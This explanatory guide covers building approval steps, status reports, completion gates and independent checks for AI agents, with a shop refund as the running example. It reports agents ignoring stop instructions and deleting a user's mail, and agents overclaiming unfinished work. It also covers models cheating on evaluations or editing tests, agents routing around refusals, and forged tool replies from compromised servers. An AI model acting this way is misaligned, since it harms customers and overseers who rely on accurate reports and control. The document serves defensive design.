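Many approval prompts show the command instead of its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

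### Approval for one exact request

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the model's context. An approval step protects the customer only if a program blocks the call until the approval arrives.

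The program must also send the same call that the customer saw. If the model generates the call again after the customer agrees, a $40 refund can become a $400 one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. Within one company, the program can prevent this simply by saving the complete request, building the preview from it, and sending exactly that request after approval, with no model in between.

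When the approval has to travel between systems, it needs a code that depends on the request. The approval service could compute

*c* = MAC(*K*; order 1042, lamp, $40.00, card 4417, version 7, valid until 15:30),

where MAC is a *message authentication code*, a short string that nobody can feasibly compute without the secret key *K*. The refund service, which also has the key, recomputes the code from the request it receives. If the amount is now $400, the codes don't match and the service pays nothing. An ordinary hash wouldn't be enough, because an agent could compute a fresh one for the changed request.

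The developer has to choose carefully which fields the approval covers. Including the agent's stated reason would void the approval whenever the model reworded it, and omitting the card would let the money go elsewhere.

Single-use codes also need to work with retries. If the service pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the agent's retry will carry a code that has already been used. A service that checks the code first will reject the retry, and the agent may report that the refund failed. The service should instead look up the idempotency key first and return the saved reply.

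### The European rule on payments

Payment law in the European Union has required this kind of approval for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers *strong customer authentication*, in which a payer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. The process produces an authentication code. For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds four requirements, known as *dynamic linking*:

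1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The code that the payment provider accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one invalidates the code.

Providers may accept each code only once and must protect the information the payer sees, since a correct code gives little protection if someone has altered the amount on the screen. The regulation does not prescribe a technology. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the code does not have to come from the payer's device.

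The rule covers payments that a payer authorises, not a shop's refund to its customer, but the shop can use the same technique. It would need to link the code to more details than the law requires. The amount and the payee don't identify what the payer is buying, so a code that matches both can still accompany a payment for the wrong lamp. For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the list of payees, but it doesn't have to match the amount each payee receives.

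The regulation also allows exceptions, because constant authentication is burdensome. In the consolidated text of September 2023, a provider may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if such payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Other exemptions cover payments to payees on the payer's trusted list, later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and transactions that the provider rates as low risk.

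### How agent payment protocols carry approval

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, extends the link to cover the purchase as well as the amount. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed records called *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying, and a linked payment mandate covers the payment. Each mandate has a matching receipt and can serve as evidence in a dispute.

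The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry these mandates, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full checkout terms, including its signature. The buyer's side then signs the whole package, so neither party can later change an item or a price without invalidating a signature.

Each kind of mandate has an open and a closed stage. A customer who is present can approve the final purchase, while one who is away signs an *open* mandate in advance, perhaps for "a desk lamp under $50 by Friday". According to the payments company Eco, the open mandate contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a lamp, it signs the *closed* mandate with its own private key, and the parties that verify the purchase check it against every constraint. This proves that the purchase was within the limits, but not that the customer saw the lamp, which could be any colour if the open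 mandate didn't specify one.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol caps the payment instead. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes it as an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry, based on what the customer selected in ChatGPT. The payment provider then returns a token that the merchant uses to collect the money. Eco's account of the protocol adds that the token names the merchant and the checkout session, and that the provider won't release the payment credentials outside the token's limits.

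| Scheme | What the approval fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU dynamic linking | The exact amount and the payee | The items |
| AP2, customer present | The items, terms and payment | Whether the merchant delivers |
| AP2, customer absent | The constraints in the open mandate | Any choice within them |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The maximum amount, the expiry, the merchant and the checkout session | The exact charge, up to the maximum |

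The Agentic Commerce Protocol also specifies how the outcome gets back to the customer. Stripe lists five statuses for a checkout: not ready for payment, ready for payment, in progress, completed and canceled. When ChatGPT completes a checkout, OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* has the merchant confirm that the order exists and return its identifiers. The merchant then sends *webhooks*, automatic messages that report each change to the order, including the original confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds. The order's status therefore comes from the merchant's system, not from the model. "Completed" refers only to the checkout, so an order with a completed checkout can still be lost in the post.

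### What people do with approval prompts

All these schemes assume that people read what they approve. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises earlier studies in which few users paid attention to the permission screens when installing an app, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The effect of security warnings depended strongly on their design.

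Yan tested approval of an agent's actions with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions, or 40%. Nearly all of them allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Without that action, the share was still 32%. Participants took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

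For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and showed participants only the doubtful ones. It correctly showed them all seven unrequested actions, and they approved 46% of them. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of this group's 245 unrequested actions, 148 (60%) ran, 133 of them after the participant approved them when prompted.

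Participants with rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they let more through, so the number of prompts can't fully explain careless approval. Yan recruited extra participants only for the third group, which weakens the comparison. The session also lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so it measured how people approve actions, not how their attention declines over weeks.

Evidence of approval fatigue comes mainly from what people report. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, users had switched to automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Neither source shows how quickly attention falls.

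The shop should therefore rarely ask for approval, and its prompts should describe the effects of the change. One preview covering all of order 1042 is better than three prompts. If the customer has already explicitly asked for the $40 refund, asking "Are you sure?" adds little. A prompt is more useful when the agent has added or chosen something itself, for example by proposing store credit because the card has expired. Developers should decide which tools need approval rather than leave that to a language model. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, a simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have.

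A refusal also needs to cover the effect of an action, not just the tool the agent asked to use. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. If a refusal blocks only the card refund tool, the agent might try to issue store credit instead.

### Six words for the state of a refund

After the change, the agent's report should claim no more than the evidence supports. For example, a web service can return the HTTP status code 202, "Accepted", to show that it has taken a request for processing but has not finished. The request may still fail, and HTTP can't send a second status code later, so the client has to ask again or wait for a separate message.

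The shop could use six words:

| Word | Evidence that permits it |
|---|---|
| Requested | The workflow's log shows that it sent the request |
| Accepted | The service replied that it will process the request, for example with a 202 |
| Pending | The system of record lists the operation as started but not finished |
| Done | The postcondition and the frame condition hold, and no outstanding request can change that |
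| Failed | The service confirms that the request ended without an effect, or its time limit has passed and an up-to-date ledger shows none |
| Unknown | The request may have had an effect, and neither the reply nor a read-back settles it |

A timeout leads to "unknown", never directly to "failed".

The report should also make clear what each word, such as "done" or "pending", refers to. The shop's ledger entry can be done while the bank's settlement, which moves the money to the card, is still pending. If the report is only "Your refund is done", a customer looking at an unchanged card statement can't tell that the settlement is pending. Banks can also send a refund back, so the report should include when the program read the state.

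### Two reports for order 1042

Suppose the agent has finished at 15:21. Left to itself, the model might write:

> Great news! I've cancelled the lamp and processed your $40 refund. You'll receive a confirmation email shortly.

A program that queries the shop's systems could produce this instead:

> Order 1042 at 15:21
>
> - Lamp: cancelled at 15:20
> - Refund: $40.00 to the card ending 4417, entered at 15:20, refund number R-58213
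> - Settlement with your bank: pending
> - Confirmation email: queued
> - Clock: still on the order
>
> I sent the money to your card because you asked for that rather than store credit. Refunds often take several days to appear. If yours doesn't appear, your bank can trace it with the refund number.

The model wrote only the last paragraph. If the refund were missing from the ledger, the first report could be identical, but the refund line in the second would have to change because the program would have no refund number to print.

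The customer can quote the report's refund number to the bank, and a support employee can use it to look up the refund without relying on the conversation. The refund service has to issue the number, since a model can easily generate something that looks like one.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason not to let the model write the status line. Agents with a set of files to review left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, agents ended 59–96% of the incomplete runs with a misleading report, in which they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

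Showing the model the real state helps it report its work accurately. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the postcondition reduced incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs (95% interval 18 to 38). When the tool's reply overstated a partly finished job, the share of correct final claims rose by 52 points, though there were only 27 such pairs. The check made no difference to a GPT model that already reported cautiously. If the status is printed directly from the check, it doesn't depend on the model's caution.

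The model's explanation can still contradict the status lines. The program should therefore give the model the finished lines before it writes the explanation, and reject any explanation that contains an amount or date missing from the records. The explanation is worth including because a ledger has no field for why the agent chose the card or what the customer should do next.

### Whether people catch a false report

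In one study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a participant asked an agent to add food to an online cart. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six attempts, it guessed the youth price, and only three of those participants noticed.

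In their study of finished answers, the researchers compared several displays. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half. Each display came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

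A more controlled study combined that list with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display, compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary log. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 using the ordinary log.

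The researchers suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The marks were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement the agent had mistakenly logged as met also got one. Such a display would mark the refund for order 1042 as complete just because the agent reported it, which is why the status should come from the ledger.

*HANSEL* (2026) describes a display that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer, in the state the agent saw, and highlights the relevant passages. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They ended with the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and in 42 of 56 with the agent's answer and ordinary links. Successful checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. The time saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy. A language model picks the passages, and it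 occasionally presented its own reasoning as page content.

Participants in these sessions only had to check the agent's work. In the first study of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where people ran several tasks at once, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. None of the studies used a status line filled from a system of record. Such a line would probably help, since the customer could read it instead of interpreting a log, but that needs testing. If people catch only about half of wrong answers even when they are looking for them, a system shouldn't rely on them to notice that a job isn't finished.

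### Who decides that the job is over

A *completion gate* is the rule that ends an agent's loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In 13, the model normally signalled when to stop, in three the *runtime* (the program that runs the loop) decided, and for one the documentation was unclear. CAMEL stops when the model writes a fixed phrase, smolagents when it calls a final-answer tool, and the OpenAI and Claude toolkits when it replies without calling a tool.

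In one run on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the phone's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second when the task required at least 200. The model still called the tool that ends the run, and the runtime stopped. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, records any text reply without a tool call as "finished", even though it has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

To test how well models know where they are in a task, Wang and colleagues had them end every message to the simulated customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. A program replayed each conversation up to that point and derived the right tag from the state. (State alone couldn't separate the two tags that apply before any action, so the program accepted either.)

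| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

Astra wrapped all its replies in a data format that the original scoring program rejected, so its figures come from a second reading of the replies with the wrapper removed. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks mostly left the tag out, and the table omits them.

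The errors mostly understated progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong but readable tags named a stage the task had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early. The newer models often failed to identify a finished task as complete, perhaps because they were waiting for the customer to confirm it. This error is also dangerous for the shop, because the agent may refund the lamp again.

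A second experiment used scripted conversations to vary one point at a time. When the researchers removed a tool needed for the last step and labelled that step as another system's responsibility, false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although no more of the task had been done. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for *them* to do. The shop's agent could make the same mistake when it hands an email to a queue. Asking again doesn't help much. In a further test, the researchers repeated the question to models that had wrongly reported completion, and all 820 replies contained the same error.

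### Comparing three gates

Wang and colleagues then measured how the gate affects the work itself. Eight models attempted 12 two-step tasks six times under each rule, for 576 runs per rule. The *marker* gate read the model's tag and ended the session if the tag was missing. The *no-tool-call* gate returned control to the user whenever the model replied without calling a tool. The *runtime-owned* gate read the environment's state and, if work remained, prompted the model to continue.

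| Gate | Task done | Ended by a missing tag | Stopped too early by a false "completed" | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Runtime-owned, plain prompt to continue | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Runtime-owned, prompt that also allows default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

The marker gate lost far more work to missing tags than to false claims. But it was unusually strict, because a practical system would prompt the model again for the missing tag before giving up. One small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also accounts for much of the gate's poor result. It finished two of 72 tasks under the marker gate and 51 without it. Without that model, the gap between the marker and no-tool-call gates shrinks from 13 points to about five.

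With a plain prompt to continue, agents completed no more tasks under the runtime-owned gate than under the marker gate. Completion rose to 81% when the prompt told the model to use the information it had, fill in defaults and carry out the remaining steps. Reading the state prevents a run from ending before the task is done, but it doesn't make an agent continue if it is waiting for an answer. The prompt that raised completion would also be risky in a shop. If order 1042 contained two lamps, an agent with permission to use defaults might pick one without asking.

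A gate for order 1042 could work like this:

1. When the agent stops calling tools, the program runs the state check.
2. If the postcondition and the frame condition hold and no request is outstanding, the program marks the job as done, prints the status lines and asks the model for the explanation.
3. If a step hasn't started, the program names the missing condition, such as "the lamp is still active", and lets the agent continue. The agent may still ask the customer a question.
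4. If an effect is pending or unknown, the program ends the agent's turn but keeps the job open, and reads the state again later.
5. If the frame condition is broken, or the agent has used up a fixed number of rounds, the program hands the job to a person.

The program has to rule out the situation in step 4 before it prompts the agent to continue, or the prompt could lead to a second refund.

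## When the check itself is wrong

The gate for order 1042 ends the job when the state check passes, so an error in the check can cause an error in the refund. If the check passes a job the agent got wrong, the shop tells the customer the refund was made when it wasn't. If the check fails a job the agent got right, the program prompts the agent to continue, and the customer may get a second refund.

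### Passing by doing nothing

Sometimes the correct outcome is no change. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a clock after the refund period has ended. The agent should look up the order, apply the rule, refuse and explain why. This leaves the system state unchanged, but so would a crash before the agent's first message.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports faulty checks in τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that sent only empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks, slightly more than a GPT-4o agent. A few other tasks accept any reply that contains the right text from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole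 database.

Testing that a condition is false before the agent starts doesn't help here, because "nothing has changed" is true from the beginning. The shop needs evidence that the agent did the work of refusing. It could require a refusal record with the order number and the rule that applies, and a log entry showing that the agent read the order first. The shop can also run a do-nothing agent through all its test cases. Every case this agent passes needs a further condition.

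A check may also look for the wrong evidence. Zhu and colleagues found an example in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of website security. One of its checks searched the database's log for a command without establishing that the database had executed it, which overstated agents' performance by 32.5%. A shop would make the same mistake if it searched its log for a refund call without establishing that the refund went through.

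### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. An agent reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited problems.

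In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One set tested for three faults in a mathematical function when the description covered only one of them.

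OpenAI picked these problems because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more. Auditing failures is also much better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak, because models mostly pass the problems with weak tests.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit that looked for both kinds in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Human engineers, five per task, classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. Weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark by the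 first count and 9.4% by the second. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may be lucky guesses at a detail missing from the description. A model can also recall the detail from its training data. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter, which it had learned from the software's release notes.

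The shop's check for order 1042 would be too narrow if it accepted only "customer request" as the refund reason when the refund service allows several. It would be too wide if it also required a deduction of loyalty points that nobody had told the agent to make. To find such faults, the shop can ask several employees to complete the same request by hand, each in their own way, in copies of the database. The check should pass all of their results. Once the agent is in use, staff should review samples of both passed and failed jobs, since a faulty check can pass bad work or fail good work.

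A good check can also stop working when the systems around it change. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. This lowered the score of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. Running the check every night on a result known to be correct would reveal such a break within a day.

### A right result reached the wrong way

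A check that compares the starting state with the final state gives the same result for any two runs that start and end in the same states. It therefore can't test rules about what happens in between, such as requiring the customer to confirm a refund before the agent issues it.

| Rule | Evidence that can reveal a violation |
|---|---|
| The refund must not exceed the lamp's price | The final ledger and the order |
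| The customer must confirm before the agent refunds | A log with the times of the confirmation and the call |
| The agent must not open other customers' orders | A log of everything the agent read |
| The agent must not cancel the clock, even briefly | A log of every change to the order |
| The agent must describe the refund policy correctly | The conversation and the policy |

With a log of steps, a program can test the confirmation rule as

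for every refund *w* there is a confirmation *a* with *t*(*a*) < *t*(*w*) and terms(*a*) = terms(*w*),

where *t* is the time of an event and the terms are the order, the item, the amount and the card. The program that executes the tool calls has to write the log, because a log written by the agent is only another claim. The last rule in the table needs a person or a language model to read the conversation.

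In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how three models reached their successes on τ-bench. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-5 acted as the judge, with access to the policy, the correct solution and the full record of each run. A success counted as clean only if the judge found none of six kinds of fault: breaking the policy, misstating it, claiming actions that didn't happen, misreporting data, ignoring the customer's wishes, or leaving a question unanswered.

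| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one fault, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success but below it on clean success.

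Cao and colleagues call these runs "corrupt successes", a term that makes many of them sound worse than they were. In the airline domain, only 24–35% of the faults, depending on the model, were actions that broke the policy. Most of the others were false or misleading statements to the customer. The measure treats both kinds of fault alike. A customer who is told the wrong refund policy has a legitimate complaint, but an unauthorised refund is a different kind of problem.

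The researchers read all 131 airline cases by hand and agreed with the judge in 94–95% of them. But this review tested only the faults that the judge found, not those it missed, and GPT-5 judged some of its own runs. The researchers also found more flaws in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act, and some of these runs passed by accident.

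### Checks that the agent can influence

In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often raised its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task prohibited. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

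| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three calculations drew on the same runs, and METR considers none of the results robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

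Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Agents had permission to change the files that held the benchmark's tests, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

The shop's agent doesn't have to be trying to deceive anyone for this to matter. An agent that writes "refunded" in the order notes, in good faith, has changed the evidence if the check reads those notes. The shop can prevent this by separating the agent from its checker:

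- The check runs under its own login, which can read the order database, the payment ledger and the mail log but can't change them.
- The agent's login can't change the check's code, its conditions or the snapshot from before the job.
- The check uses only evidence that the agent can't write itself. The refund service writes the ledger, so the agent can add an entry only by making a refund.
- If the agent tries to alter the evidence, the program marks the run as invalid and hands it to a person.

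A benchmark should also keep agents from reading the expected answers. In the shop, reading the condition does little harm, because an agent that can't write to the ledger can satisfy "one new $40 refund" only by paying the refund.

A second check helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. The probability that both miss a failed refund is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

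Suppose two checks each miss 10% of failures. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of failures get past both. But if the first check reads the ledger and the second reads an order page that copies its "refunded" field from the ledger, the second will repeat every error in the ledger, and up to 10% of failures can get past both. The card processor's record would be a better second source.

### State that changes between the check and the write

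A check before an action can be correct when it runs and out of date a moment later. Suppose the agent reads order 1042 and finds that the lamp hasn't shipped. While the model generates its next call, the warehouse ships the lamp. The agent then cancels and refunds an item that is already on its way to the customer. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. They judged that 56 of the tasks, done in the standard way, included a read whose result could be out of date by the time a later call relied on it. Combining the read and the write into a single tool cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With two other defences added, the share of runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12%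 to 8%. A shorter gap makes an accidental race less likely, but the state can still change during it.

Agents that work through a web browser cannot fully prevent a page from changing between the check and the action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that browsers have no single operation that both checks a page and acts on it. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes testing for relevant changes to the page immediately before the agent acts.

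A database can check the condition as part of the write. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of protecting 16 kinds of change in a PostgreSQL database. In the main test, a second program altered the data between the check and the write. Only some of these alterations made the planned write unsafe.

| Protection | Unsafe writes, out of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
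|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| A separate check, then the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| A version tag held by the runtime | 0% | 80% |
| The condition inside the write | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was useless here because the change always came just after it. When other programs wrote at random times, the check let unsafe writes through in at most 0.2% of attempts. So checking immediately before the write prevents most accidents, but not an attack by someone who can time a change to fall between the check and the write.

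With a version tag, a support employee's note on order 1042 would needlessly block the lamp's cancellation. The condition "cancel the lamp if it is active and has not shipped" avoids that problem, but it protects only against dangers the developer thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The conditions didn't stop any of the five in any trial. The version tag stopped the three that changed the same record, but not the two that changed a different table.

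The runtime should hold the version tag, because models miscopy it. When the database used the version number the model had written, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small model, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. If a model sees version 7 but writes 8, and someone else's change moves the record to version 8, the numbers match and the unsafe write goes through.

The notice an agent receives after a blocked write also affects whether it retries. In cases where no retry was safe, four small models retried 48.2% of the time when the notice contained only a version-change message and an out-of-date copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when the notice named the failed condition and gave the current value.

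### Forged replies and signed receipts

An attacker who controls a tool server can make it return false replies. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) warns that people may find false information more convincing when a model repeats it in an authoritative voice. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives the example of a compromised server that replaces "true" with "false" in the reply to a safety check. In the paper's main dataset, 81.9% of the attacks altered both the agent's request and the reply. An attacker could do the same to order 1042 by sending the $40 to another card and returning a reply that shows the customer's card number. If the state check queries the ledger through the same server, it may get the same false answer, so it needs its own connection to the ledger.

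*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes signed records of tool calls. The runtime executes each call and creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a message authentication code. The model never has the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

Receipts would expose some of the false reports described earlier. If an agent claims to have refunded the lamp without calling the refund service, it has no receipt to cite. A program also has to compare the receipt's input with the claim, because the agent could cite a genuine receipt for somebody else's refund. In the printed format, the signature doesn't cover the field for the number of results, so the program should count the results in the output instead of relying on that field.

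A valid receipt proves only that the runtime recorded a call and a reply. The runtime will also sign a premature acknowledgement or a forged reply. Receipts are useful because they record the agent's steps in a log the agent can't alter, but the shop still has to read the ledger to find out whether the customer has been paid.

### When the record is wrong

Even an independent check with a good condition depends on the record it reads. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures what happens when a program enforces a record that contains errors. In its simulated projects, mostly in procurement, a user gives an agent instructions over 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway and mentions finished steps again without wanting them redone. An episode succeeds only if the agent does every required step and nothing it shouldn't.

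The researchers varied how the agent received the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps. The table gives Qwen3-235B's success rates on ten-step projects, each measured over 128 episodes.

| How the record reached the agent | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the conversation so far | 38% | 80% |
| As an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
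| As an instruction for each turn | 84% | 88% |
| As an instruction, with a program that refuses actions that conflict with the record | 98% | 95% |

They then introduced errors into the program's record. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% when episodes averaged 0.8 errors, to 41% at 1.9, and to 6% at 6.5. A single step wrongly recorded as done could make an episode fail.

The record also contained errors when no one had deliberately corrupted it, because a model built it by reading the project plan. Across ten sets of enforcement runs, Qwen3-235B left out 68 required steps, and the record wrongly listed 35 of them as blocked. The program also relied on a model to match each request to a step. With reworded requests, 97.6% of the matches were still correct, but success under enforcement fell from 100% to 78%.

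Enforcement helped most when the record was enough to determine whether an action was allowed. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when to act on an earlier instruction, the strictest version lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to 0.55, compared with 0.63 when the model had only the conversation. The program refused about 22 of the model's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

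Refusals can also lead to false reports. After 70 of 86 refusals, the smaller model's message read as if it had done the work, because the program didn't report the refusal until the next turn. When the program reported the refusal in the same turn, none of 89 messages read that way.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a validator that looks for faults in the record without access to the right answer. It flagged every episode in which an error in the record had blocked correct work. When the program gave advice in those episodes instead of refusing actions, it no longer blocked any correct action.

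Suppose an employee mistakenly records another order's refund as the lamp refund for order 1042. A program that relies on the ledger will then reject the customer's genuine refund. It should immediately return an error to the agent that identifies the ledger entry, and the agent should pass the case to someone who can correct the ledger. A ledger entry for money that never moved would have the opposite effect, letting a missing refund pass the check. The shop can look for both errors by comparing its ledger with the card processor's settlement report every day. A mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong, so someone has to trace the payment before correcting either.
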